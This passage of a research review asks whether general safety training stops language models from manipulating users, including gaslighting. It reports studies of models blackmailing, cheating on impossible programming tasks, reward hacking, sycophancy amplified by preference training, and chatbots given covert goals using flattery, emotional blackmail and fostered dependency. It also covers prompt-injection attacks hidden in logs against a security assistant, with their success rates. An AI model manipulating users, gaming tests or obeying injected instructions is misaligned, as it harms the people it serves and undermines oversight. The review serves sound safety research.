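| Similar dilemmas, with the model acting well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model also reasoning about ethics and values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

Thousands of examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation helped only a little, while examples with good reasoning helped much more. The advice conversations were the most efficient, even though the model in them was advising someone else and used no tools. Their effect depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution; without it, the rate was 19%.

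The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of reasons from the effect of examples. The researchers got replies with more ethical reasoning by giving the model instructions that also favoured openness, respect for rules and deference to human decisions. Those attitudes may have helped independently of the reasoning. The amount of data doesn't explain the results, which were similar when every dataset had 8,000 conversations.

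Kutasov and colleagues also describe a drawback of training on situations that resemble a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero after such training. But in situations far from that training, the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied on the broader methods. The gaslighting study's protective training may have the same weakness, since its test conversations resembled its training data. This is an argument for testing for gaslighting but keeping conversations like those in the test out of training.

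The researchers do think direct training makes sense for narrow problems, such as a particular trick that gets past a model's safeguards. The case for training on gaslighting data therefore depends partly on whether gaslighting is a narrow fault or one sign of a general disregard for users. The experiments don't settle this, because none of the three main tests involved manipulating a user in conversation. Even blackmail counts as coercion rather than manipulation under Akbulut and colleagues' definitions.

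Two other 2026 projects train models to apply principles beyond the ones in their training data. *Self-CTRL* trains a model so that its stated principles and its actual replies match. Consistency also improved for principles and types of request left out of training. However, a more consistent model isn't necessarily safer, because it can become more consistent by accurately describing its bad behaviour. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* trains a model to criticise and revise its drafts against principles drawn at random from a large pool, so that developers can give it new principles after training. If this worked for manipulation, a developer could add a principle against gaslighting without building a gaslighting dataset.

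### What the spread of bad behaviour suggests

Some of the best-known evidence for shared structure comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in many unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident when they trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful advice and deceptive answers. Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes in music.

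Training a model on insecure code can also make it deceptive, even though nothing in the code teaches deception, so the two behaviours probably share a cause. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to internal features that correspond to toxic personas. Strengthening these features makes a model misbehave across a wide range of tasks. If manipulation also depends on them, safety training that weakens them would reduce manipulation without mentioning it.

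But general safety training may not secure such features firmly. The same researchers repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Bad data made it about as broadly misaligned as the version with safety training, so the safety training had given little protection against this kind of damage.

Refusals of different kinds of harmful requests also seem to be connected. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) found that models trained to comply with harmful requests in one category then complied in nearly all categories. On a scale from 1 to 5 (most harmful), their replies averaged about 4.6 across all categories, and replies in the trained category scored only slightly higher than the rest. The main exception was training on privacy violations, which spread less. The study used two small models, Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters)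 and Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

This fits the idea that a model treats many harms as one kind of thing. It also fits the simpler explanation that the model has one general habit of refusing, which the training removed. The second explanation gives much less reason to expect safety training to cover gaslighting, because a habit of refusing doesn't prevent it.

Kabir and Tiganj's other results favour the second explanation. Some of their models still rated harmful requests as clear policy violations while complying with them. When the researchers told such models to reflect on safety before answering, the average harm score fell from 5.0 to 1.0 for Qwen and from 5.0 to 2.7 for Llama. These models had kept their concept of harm but no longer acted on it by default, so a model may be able to define gaslighting correctly and still do it.

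Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that bad training gives a model a generally evil persona. They argue that misbehaviour spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the training data, as the model represents them. To measure the resemblance, they recorded the model's internal activity for each prompt before the harmful training and computed

distance = 1 − cos(a, μ)

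Here a is the activity for the test prompt, written as a list of numbers, and μ is the average activity for the training prompts. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction, so a small distance means the model represents the test prompt much like the training prompts. The researchers then trained the models on harmful data and scored their replies to 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Replies tended to be less harmful the further the prompt was from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

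The format of the data mattered too. Rewriting harmful advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. The researchers also looked for a single direction in the models' internal activity that would correspond to misalignment in general. In the model Olmo, bad medical and bad financial advice produced similar directions, but the medical direction had almost nothing in common with the insecure-code direction. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical direction lowered it to 1.3%.

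If safety training spreads in the same way, how well it covers a new harm depends on how closely conversations about that harm resemble the safety data. Training on requests for bomb-making instructions might do little to prevent harm in a chat about a failed exam, while training on considerate replies to unhappy people might help a great deal. Li, Dai and colleagues studied only harmful training, and only fine-tuning on example answers, so this is still a prediction. A developer could test it, because the distance between those conversations and the safety data can be measured before any safety training.

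### Does good behaviour spread as readily as bad?

In the gaslighting study, protective data also led two models to give fewer dangerous answers, which suggests that good behaviour can spread. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale at OpenAI. They wrote descriptions of 15 good traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and protecting people with less power in a situation. A model then generated conversations that called for these traits in 12 fields, including health, law and education. The researchers used the conversations for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

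They trained two models with the same amount of computing. One used the standard data throughout, and the other had 5% of that data replaced with the new conversations. The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests from outside the training data, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the decline was significant on three.

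A stricter experiment trained a model only on conversations about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, 14 of them significantly. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Another experiment used the conversations about all the good traits but rewarded replies for being helpful and following instructions. That model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests. The gains therefore came from rewarding good behaviour, not from the conversation topics alone.

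These are the strongest results in favour of broad coverage, but they don't show that a model will stop manipulating people if its training never mentions manipulation. One of the 15 traits, willingness to accept correction, explicitly includes avoiding manipulation. Truthfulness and protecting people's agency are also close to the opposite of gaslighting. The training was general in that it covered many situations, but the traits already described much of what makes gaslighting wrong.

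The test closest to manipulation measures whether a model encourages unhealthy emotional reliance. The score rose from 0.825 to a perfect 1.000, while the share of refusals rose from 7% to 40%. Refusing more often can't fully explain the gain, because the score also rose from 0.874 to 1.000 on questions that neither model refused. The extra refusals do make the model less useful in emotional conversations, though in everyday chats refusals rose only from 1.5% to 2.7%.

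The same researchers' data allow a rough comparison of how far good and bad behaviour spread. Training an earlier version of the model on bad medical advice lowered its scores by 0.36 on a general misalignment test and by 0.46 on a set of alignment questions. Good health training raised the scores by 0.037, which was not statistically significant, and 0.043. Scores before the good training were already 0.840 and 0.940 out of 1, which left little room for improvement. The good training closed about 23% of the remaining gap on the first test and 72% on the second. The two experiments also used different amounts and kinds of training, so they can't establish that bad behaviour spreads more easily.

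Training on good traits may also limit the spread of bad behaviour. When the model trained this way was given the same bad medical advice, its scores on the two tests fell by only 0.08 and 0.07. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that the comparison model skipped this stage of reinforcement learning, so other reinforcement learning might have given similar protection.

If one underlying character controlled all of a model's behaviour, models that did well on one alignment test should do well on most others. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 tests and found an average correlation between tests of 0.107. This is very weak, though higher than chance would produce, since shuffling the scores gave averages between about −0.02 and 0.03. Two tests of sycophancy correlated strongly with each other, but two tests of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing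 the task as intended, did not. Good behaviour seems to have some common causes, but a high score on one test is poor evidence of a high score on another, so developers can't infer a low rate of gaslighting from good results on other tests.

### A result from security software

*SecureCAI* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports that general and specialised training gave very different results against attacks that neither had covered. The system helps security analysts read logs, emails and suspicious programs. Attackers can hide instructions to the model in this material, such as an order in a log to report no problems. The attack success rate is the share of these attempts that make the model do what the attacker wants.

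The researchers compared standard constitutional training with their own version, which adds principles written for security work. Under one principle, the model should keep the analyst's instructions separate from any instructions it finds in the material. They tested both versions on four kinds of attack absent from the training data.

| Unseen attack | Standard constitutional training | SecureCAI |
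|---|---|---|
| Manipulating the model over several messages | 52.3% | 7.8% |
| Disguising instructions with unusual encoding | 44.7% | 6.2% |
| Disguising the meaning of instructions | 48.1% | 8.4% |
| Asking the model to play a role | 56.8% | 9.1% |
| Average | 50.5% | 7.9% |

Ali and colleagues credit the result to principles that capture what safety requires, rather than to memorised attacks. That supports the view that principles can extend to new cases. But these principles are specific to security, and standard constitutional training, which is closer to general safety training, failed about half the time. When the researchers removed the security principles from SecureCAI, the success rate of the main set of attacks rose from 4.3% to 18.9%. SecureCAI also filters its inputs, so training isn't responsible for all of its advantage.

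The result is weak evidence about models manipulating users, because in these attacks someone manipulates the model. The security model can follow the fairly clear rule of ignoring instructions that come from the material it is analysing. No comparable rule separates a gaslighting reply from an honest but unwelcome remark, because the difference depends on the evidence for the remark and its effect on the person. The unseen attacks were also new ways of causing a harm already covered in training, whereas gaslighting would be a new harm for a model whose training never mentioned it.

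## Why might safety training miss manipulation?

People who expect safety training to miss manipulation can point to four possible causes. The training may cover far fewer situations than the model can handle. It may teach the model to judge requests, when the manipulation is in the answer. It may depend on alarming words, which manipulation seldom contains. Training that rewards replies for pleasing people may also teach the model to flatter them. These causes need different remedies, not all of which involve a dataset aimed at manipulation.

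### Abilities that safety training never reached

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an influential early account of why safety-trained models still misbehave, describes two problems. The first, mismatched generalisation, arises because a model learns its abilities from much larger and more varied data than its safety training uses, so it can respond capably in situations where it never learned to be careful. The second, competing objectives, arises because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and some prompts make these aims conflict. The leading models of 2023 had both problems despite extensive safety training.

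A model can learn to imitate manipulation during pretraining, from novels, sales scripts and online arguments. A company could also create an objective that competes with safety training by telling its chatbot to stop customers from cancelling, since a guilt trip may serve that instruction better than honest advice.

Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger wouldn't solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what developers train for, and a more capable model has more abilities for safety training to miss.

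*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap of this kind in much newer models. It tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, but only 18% to 25% of the time when they controlled a simulated robot, depending on the type of control. Missing information doesn't explain the whole drop. When the text samples included the same list of objects as the robot trials, the models refused the burner task in 51 of 70 text samples and in none of the robot trials.

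Some of these failures had little to do with values. On a real robot, models often misidentified an object or didn't work out what would happen to it. In 174 runs where a model went ahead with the burner task, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire. But GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes recognised a doll and stabbed it anyway, although it had refused to in every text sample.

Robot control is also very different from the chats that make up most safety training, while a conversation about a failed exam is an ordinary chat. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the risk of manipulation by AI agents in unfamiliar roles than by chatbots.

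*The Missing Half* (2026) tests more directly whether training against one class of harm reduces another. The researchers trained models to refuse 100 harmful questions and answer 100 harmless ones that might look suspicious, then measured risks that arise while a model is still in training. Refusal training didn't reliably reduce these risks, and the researchers call for specialised methods. However, 100 refusals are a tiny amount of safety training, so the result doesn't show what a full programme would achieve.

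The best reply to this first argument is that developers can make general training more varied. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, found that the style of a harmful request affected the safety of nearly all the 36 models they tested. They then added a small amount of safety data to ordinary fine-tuning data and matched the styles of the two, which preserved safety better than five other defences. They varied the safety data without building a dataset for each harm. A developer could similarly add emotional conversations and requests for personal advice to general safety training, with manipulation as only one of the faults to avoid.

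### Harmful answers to innocent requests

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write messages that will make his girlfriend doubt her memory of an argument, and the chatbot refuses. A woman then asks it to help her apologise to her sister, because they remember a family dinner differently. The chatbot writes a warm apology but also tells the woman that she tends to remember things in whatever way suits her, though nothing she wrote supports that. Unlike the man's request, hers was innocent, and all the harm came from the chatbot's answer.

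Refusal training prepares a model for users who want help causing harm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI traditionally taught its models to comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. Such training would teach a model to help a user with a harmless request, but not to avoid manipulating that user while helping.

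Safety tests can have the same blind spot. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, collected 41,944 replies from seven open models to about 6,000 prompts. The label on the prompt matched the label on the reply in 50.46% of cases, barely better than chance. This shows that a harmful request and a harmful answer are different things. But most of the mismatches resembled the man's case, in which a suspicious prompt gets a safe reply. The study couldn't have revealed how often the woman's case occurs, because its judge checked only whether a reply complied with a malicious intent, and the remark about her memory is safe by that standard.

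Developers can respond by training on the safety of answers, and OpenAI did this for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues call the method safe-completion training. During reinforcement learning, each reply to a safety-related prompt earns

reward = h × s

Each reply is scored from 0 to 1 on helpfulness (h) and on how well it follows OpenAI's written safety policy (s). A seriously unsafe reply gets no reward, however helpful it is. In a controlled comparison, people judged 90% of the new model's replies safe, against 87% for a model with refusal training. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

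Yuan and colleagues tested the method on prompts about wrongdoing, erotic content, hate speech and private information, but not on manipulation. Whether it would prevent the remark to the woman depends on what the scores measure. Suppose her apology scores 0.9 for helpfulness. If no policy mentions manipulation, s is 1 and the reward is 0.9, so the model isn't penalized for the remark. If a policy does mention it and s falls to 0.3, the reward falls to 0.27.

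Even without such a policy, the remark might lower the helpfulness score, because the user's well-being counts toward it. But a reply can also score highly just by doing what the user asked, so a well-written apology could make up for the insult. A more basic problem is that a request for help with an apology may not count as a safety-related prompt, in which case the model would never receive a safety score for its reply.

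This second argument is therefore strong against refusal training but much weaker against general safety training. Developers could apply the safety score to ordinary requests and add manipulation to the written scoring policy without having to collect gaslighting conversations.

### Few alarming words and many messages

The woman's chatbot also used no word that would look dangerous on its own. By contrast, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that two widely used test collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, rely heavily on openly negative wording, such as "steal" and "without getting caught". People with bad intentions would usually avoid such phrases. The requests are also repetitive, and more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 have a near-duplicate in the same collection. A model could do well on these tests partly by recognising the vocabulary.

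Models react to individual words. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added one alarming but unrelated word to harmful requests that eight models had answered. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points. One model could identify the added word as out of place when asked separately, but the word still made it refuse more often.

Refusal training can teach a model to link refusal to everything in a harmful request, including the harmless parts. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful parts from such requests. A small model refused about 4% of the harmless remainders before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone.

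The model still refused 96% of simple maths problems after the researchers added about 22,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers to its training data. When they instead used 248 harmless requests modelled on the harmful ones, it refused only 1%, though it became slightly less safe on harmful requests. The researchers used models whose earlier safeguards had been removed, and their training was much cruder than a large developer's. But the experiment shows that a few well-chosen examples can correct a false association better than many unrelated ones, which is one of the better arguments for targeted data.

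Safety filters, which check a model's replies, may learn similar shortcuts. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examines the data used to train these filters. In two datasets, replies to harmful prompts that contained refusal phrases were almost always labeled "harmless". A filter could learn to classify replies by the phrase alone. The toxicity detector in the gaslighting study had a related weakness, since it looked for rude words and missed politely phrased harm.

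There is good evidence that wording isn't the main influence on refusals. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), removing alarming words from harmful requests hardly changed how often the models refused, so they had apparently learned to recognise the harm itself. This may be compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result, because a single word is more likely to change a model's response to a request it sometimes answers than to one that is clearly harmful.

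Manipulation can also build up over many messages. A chatbot might ask a user now and then whether she is sure she remembers something correctly. Each question is reasonable on its own, but after 20 of them she may trust her memory less. A developer's judge that scores one reply at a time could pass all 20.

Akbulut and colleagues argue that a fixed set of prompts can't fully measure manipulation, because a manipulative attempt succeeds only if a person changes their view. Tests with simulated users, such as *CogManip*, allow longer conversations, but their results depend on how closely the simulated users resemble real people.

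General training could still cover slow manipulation, but developers would need to include long conversations and use judges who read them from the beginning. The judges would need enough time to notice a pattern that no single message reveals.

### How training on approval produces flattery

The fourth argument suggests that some safety training makes manipulation worse, while the others suggest that it may do too little. In 2022, Perez and colleagues documented sycophancy in language models and found that it tended to increase with model size. A year later, Sharma and colleagues found it in several released assistants. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), they also found that people comparing replies were more likely to prefer those that matched the user's views.

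*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes how raters' preference for agreement passes into a model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with people comparing pairs of replies. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters choose a reply that agrees with the user over one that corrects the mistake 60% of the time. They may do so because the agreeing reply seems kinder or because they share the false belief.

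Developers next train a reward model to give each reply a score r that accounts for these choices. For replies a and b, the usual formula is

probability that raters prefer a to b = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Direct preference optimisation uses the same function σ. For the agreeing reply to be preferred 60% of the time, it must score log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the other reply.

Finally, developers train the chatbot to earn high scores without drifting too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, each reply's new probability is proportional to

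original probability × e^(k × r)

where k is how strongly the training pursues reward. If the model originally agreed half the time and had only these two replies to choose from, it would agree 60% of the time when k is 1 and 88% of the time when k is 5. A mild preference among raters has become a strong habit in the model.

By the same mathematics, training can also reduce sycophancy. If raters had chosen the correction 60% of the time, the model would agree with the false belief only 12% of the time when k is 5. Training on approval therefore increases such agreement only when agreeing replies tend to earn more reward than corrections.

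Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each one, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies that agreed had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of replies, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the rest.

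That is a problem for anyone hoping more of the same training will fix sycophancy, but it affects a minority of these questions. Human preferences also don't always favour flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that in three collections of human comparisons, the preferred replies were only somewhat more validating on average, and the preference for validation was often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

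Training on feedback from a chatbot's own users may be riskier. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people trusted a sycophantic model more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Claude conversations that the researchers had classified as potentially disempowering for the user got an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings from users. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better one. Still, a developer who trained on such ratings could be rewarding harm. OpenAI blamed an excessively flattering GPT-4o update on an overreliance on short-term user feedback.

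### Does sycophancy start earlier?

The strongest reply is that models are sycophantic before they learn from anyone's preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured three kinds of sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic replies.

| Kind of sycophancy | Model | After pretraining | After example answers | After preference training |
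|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Siding with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Protecting the user's self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
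| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning on example answers raised the scores for opinions and self-image by 8 to 35 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may contribute more than human preferences. Human preferences could still contribute indirectly, because developers often use older chatbots to write example answers, and those chatbots may have learned to please raters.

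Three of the four increases occurred in OLMo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces that model's sycophancy to preference training, in which it learned from pairs of better and worse replies. Training it to imitate only the better replies increased sycophancy less than half as much. The model had apparently learned from the difference between the two replies, even where the better one wasn't openly sycophantic. Together, the two studies suggest that the effect of preference training depends heavily on the model and its data.

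Different kinds of sycophancy can also appear at different stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Every version that had only been pretrained already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, especially if it came from a professor rather than someone unreliable. But these versions mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected, while all the versions with further training gave in more often.

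That seems to contradict the table, where all three models dropped correct answers most often after pretraining. The results may differ because Yao and colleagues' user only expressed doubt, whereas Yang and colleagues' user also offered justifications and citations. A model is deferring to the user when it gives in to a bare objection, but it may be weighing what looks like evidence when the user cites a source.

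Training on approval may produce sycophancy without producing every kind of manipulation. People comparing replies will probably dislike an insulting remark about their memory, so this training may well reduce gaslighting. It is more likely to miss manipulation that feels pleasant, such as flattery that makes someone rely on the chatbot or encouragement to ignore friends who disagree. The fourth argument is therefore a reason to expect coverage to differ between kinds of manipulation.

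### Which remedy fits which cause?

If safety training hasn't covered enough situations, the natural remedy is broader general training. The same remedy applies if developers have been scoring the safety of requests instead of answers, provided that they extend the scoring to ordinary conversations. In neither case do they need a separate gaslighting dataset, but in both they need a separate test for gaslighting.

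Reliance on alarming words further strengthens the case for a separate test, and one test may not be enough. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), the models that manipulated most in one task weren't necessarily the worst in another. A developer would need to test several kinds of conversation, including long ones with no openly hostile language. A dataset is worthwhile if those tests reveal a specific false association that a few matched examples could correct, as in Xue and colleagues' experiment.

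Sycophancy provides the best case for a targeted defence, since more comparisons by the same raters could strengthen the fault. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief:

corrected reward = r − λA

Here A is 1 if the reply agrees and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the size of the penalty. They prove that, with the right λ, this is the smallest change to the trained model that stops the training from increasing sycophancy. In practice, the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement. This is hard when a reply only hints at agreement, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

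Removing bad examples may be less effective. The OLMo 3 researchers filtered out up to 60,000 training examples they had linked to sycophancy, and this had little effect, although the same technique worked for other behaviours.

Training a model on a dataset aimed at one harm can also make it less safe on other requests. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on psychologically informed refusals. The model did well on requests like those in its new training data, but it refused only 17% of a separate set of 200 unsafe requests, down from 59% before the fine-tuning. A developer who tested only for the harm the dataset targeted would have considered the fine-tuning a success.

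## Which kinds of manipulation do recent models still show in tests?

Training on approval should reduce open gaslighting more than it reduces flattery or encouragement to rely on a chatbot. Recent tests broadly fit this prediction, though it is less clear whether safety training is the reason.

*CogManip* (June 2026) reports detailed results on individual tactics. The researchers used a model to generate 1,000 scenarios and screened them by hand. In each one, a user brings a chatbot a dilemma, such as how to invest a pension without risking any of it. There are 200 scenarios each for emotional support, unclear rules, civic issues, consumer advice and life planning. Thirteen models played the chatbot for four turns per scenario, which produced 13,000 dialogues. GPT-4o played the user and scored every dialogue from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulative tactics.

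GPT-4o also rated, from 0 to 1, how well the user resisted influence and kept their own judgement. The last column of the table shows how each tactic's score correlated with this resistance rating. A negative number means users resisted less when the tactic was stronger.

| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Average score | Correlation with resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering feedback | Uses excessive praise or empathy to win trust | Above 3 | −0.33 |
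| Tactical deception | Claims to share the user's goal while pursuing another | Above 3 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Strategic sandbagging | Poses as neutral while steering the user | Above 3 | +0.34 |
| Obfuscation | Blurs a concept to play down a risk | 2 to 3 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Perspectival subversion | Blames an outside problem on the user's sensitivity or anxiety | 2 to 3 | −0.47 |
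| Fostering dependency | Suggests that the user can't manage without it | 2 to 3 | −0.73 |
| Emotional blackmail | Uses guilt or fear for others to force agreement | Below 1 | −0.81 |
| Fabrication | Invents facts or figures | Below 1 | −0.57 |
| Doubling down | Defends an error after the user has pointed it out | 0 | None |
| Denying facts | Disputes experiences the user has described | 0 | None |

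The last two tactics never appeared in the 13,000 dialogues. They resemble Podosky's first-order gaslighting, while obfuscation and perspectival subversion come from his second-order form. A single gaslighting score would therefore have averaged these two absent tactics with others that occurred regularly.

The researchers suggest that ordinary safety training strongly penalises open denial, and that models now tend to use subtler tactics instead. This is plausible, but they did not test it. All 13 models had already had this training, so the researchers had no untrained model to compare them with. They cite Li and colleagues, who built their gaslighting conversations around second-order wrongs and so didn't measure open denial either.

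The scenarios may also have given the models few chances to use the two tactics. A chatbot can double down on a mistake only after a user points it out, and it can deny a user's experience only after the user describes it. In at least three of the five kinds of scenario, users were asking about a choice they had not yet made. Researchers could test this explanation by running the same scenarios on a model from before its safety training, with users who correct errors and recall past events. Without that comparison, the zeros show only that the two tactics are rare in dialogues like these.

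### Why GPT-5.4 stands out

The 15 scores add up to a total between 0 and 150. Four models averaged above 30: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each scored significantly higher than all nine other models, and 28 of these 36 differences were large by the usual statistical standard.

The four models with the highest manipulation scores are also among the most capable in the test. They are four of the five tested models rated above 1420 on Arena, a site where people choose between replies from anonymous models. The researchers conclude that greater ability may increase the risk of manipulation. A more capable model can presumably make better use of what it knows about a user's weaknesses.

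GPT-5.4, the exception, had the second-highest Arena rating (1468) but a significantly lower manipulation score than the other four models, so high ability doesn't have to produce a high score. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's later training or safety constraints may explain the difference, although comparing finished models isn't enough to tell which part of their training mattered.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 extra instructions. In the hostile version, they told the models to put a particular outcome first, such as steering the user toward one option or making the user more dependent. In the benign version, they told the models to be objective and complete, respect the user's autonomy and avoid emotional intervention. Neither version much changed how well users resisted GPT-5.4.

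DeepSeek-V3.2 reacted much more strongly. The hostile instructions raised its score for fostering dependency by 0.70 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36. The benign instructions lowered them by 1.41 and 1.03. A short instruction can therefore reduce some kinds of manipulation without new training data, at least in this model. But the benign instructions also raised its scores for obfuscation and perspectival subversion, so a developer who measured only emotional blackmail would have missed those increases.

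Some of GPT-5.4's advantage may come from how little private reasoning it wrote. The models had to write down this reasoning before each reply, and the judge read it for signs of a plan to manipulate. GPT-5.4 wrote less than any other model, and well under two-thirds as much as any of the four high scorers, so the judge had less evidence against it. Length can't fully explain the scores, because Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the most reasoning and still scored below the top four.

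### How the test's instructions affect the scores

*CogManip* gave every model a performance target, described the user's vulnerabilities and told the model never to mention the target. Few ordinary chatbots would receive such an instruction. The results are therefore relevant to a company that secretly sets up an assistant to steer its customers, but they don't show how often the same models would manipulate someone who asked for advice in a normal chat.

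The instruction also makes some tactics almost unavoidable. A model that obeys it must pursue a goal while hiding that goal from the user, which is close to the definitions of tactical deception and strategic sandbagging. These are two of the three most frequent tactics in the results, and their scores may reflect obedience more than a tendency to manipulate.

The judge's instructions also push scores up. They allowed GPT-4o to count a single extra empathetic sentence as manipulation and discouraged it from giving a zero lightly. The average for flattering feedback is therefore hard to interpret, since ordinary kindness could add a few points. The two zeros are more convincing, because GPT-4o found no case of open denial even under those instructions.

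Fourteen people scored 1,680 of the dialogues as a check. After the researchers adjusted for each person's scoring habits, the human scores correlated with the judge's at 0.459, which is well above chance but leaves a lot of disagreement. People also used the scale differently from one another. Some gave totals from 0 to 120, while the judge's totals were mostly between 20 and 40.

The sandbagging score rose with users' resistance, although a manipulative tactic should weaken resistance if it works. Perhaps a chatbot that sounds neutral leaves people freer to decide, even when it has a secret preference, or perhaps the judge scored real neutrality as fake. The DeepSeek experiment supports the second explanation, because telling the model to be objective raised both its sandbagging score and its users' resistance. If that explanation is right, the total score partly penalises balanced advice.

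The researchers also report a correlation of −0.89 between total manipulation and resistance. The same judge scored both for each dialogue after listing the manipulation it had found, so the correlation isn't independent evidence that the tactics work. The user was also GPT-4o, and was instructed to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the chatbot targeted a weakness.

The results for dependency and perspectival subversion are more convincing because both tactics appeared regularly, neither follows as directly from the instruction to hide a goal, and users resisted less where the scores were higher. Perspectival subversion tended to appear early in a dialogue, while encouragement to depend on the chatbot and emotional blackmail came later. A test that stopped after one reply would probably underestimate these later tactics.

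### What happened when people talked to a model?

Akbulut and colleagues tested one model, Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people rather than simulated users. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, for example, they might say how far they supported live facial recognition by the police. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health experiments they chose between two food supplements. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

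- The first group talked to a model with a covert goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- The second group talked to a model with a covert goal but no instructions to manipulate. The researchers told this model not to invent information or deceive anyone.
- The control group read information cards that favoured one side.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser, or giving up part of their payment for a donation, an investment or a supplement trial. At the end, the researchers told them that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

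A language model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, and attempts to make users doubt their own perception, such as gaslighting. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only a covert goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning other groups.

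The 8.8% is the more worrying figure for general safety training, because nobody had asked the model to manipulate and its instructions forbade deception. But the model still had a side to argue for. A separate run with simulated participants included a version that was told only to help the participant decide. It used manipulative cues in 1.9% of replies, compared with 22.3% for the version with a covert goal. Much of the manipulation seems to depend on what the company running the chatbot wants from it.

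The rates for simulated participants were also more than twice those for real people in both steered conditions. The researchers think simulated participants behave differently in conversation. This is another reason not to treat the frequencies in *CogManip* as estimates for real users.

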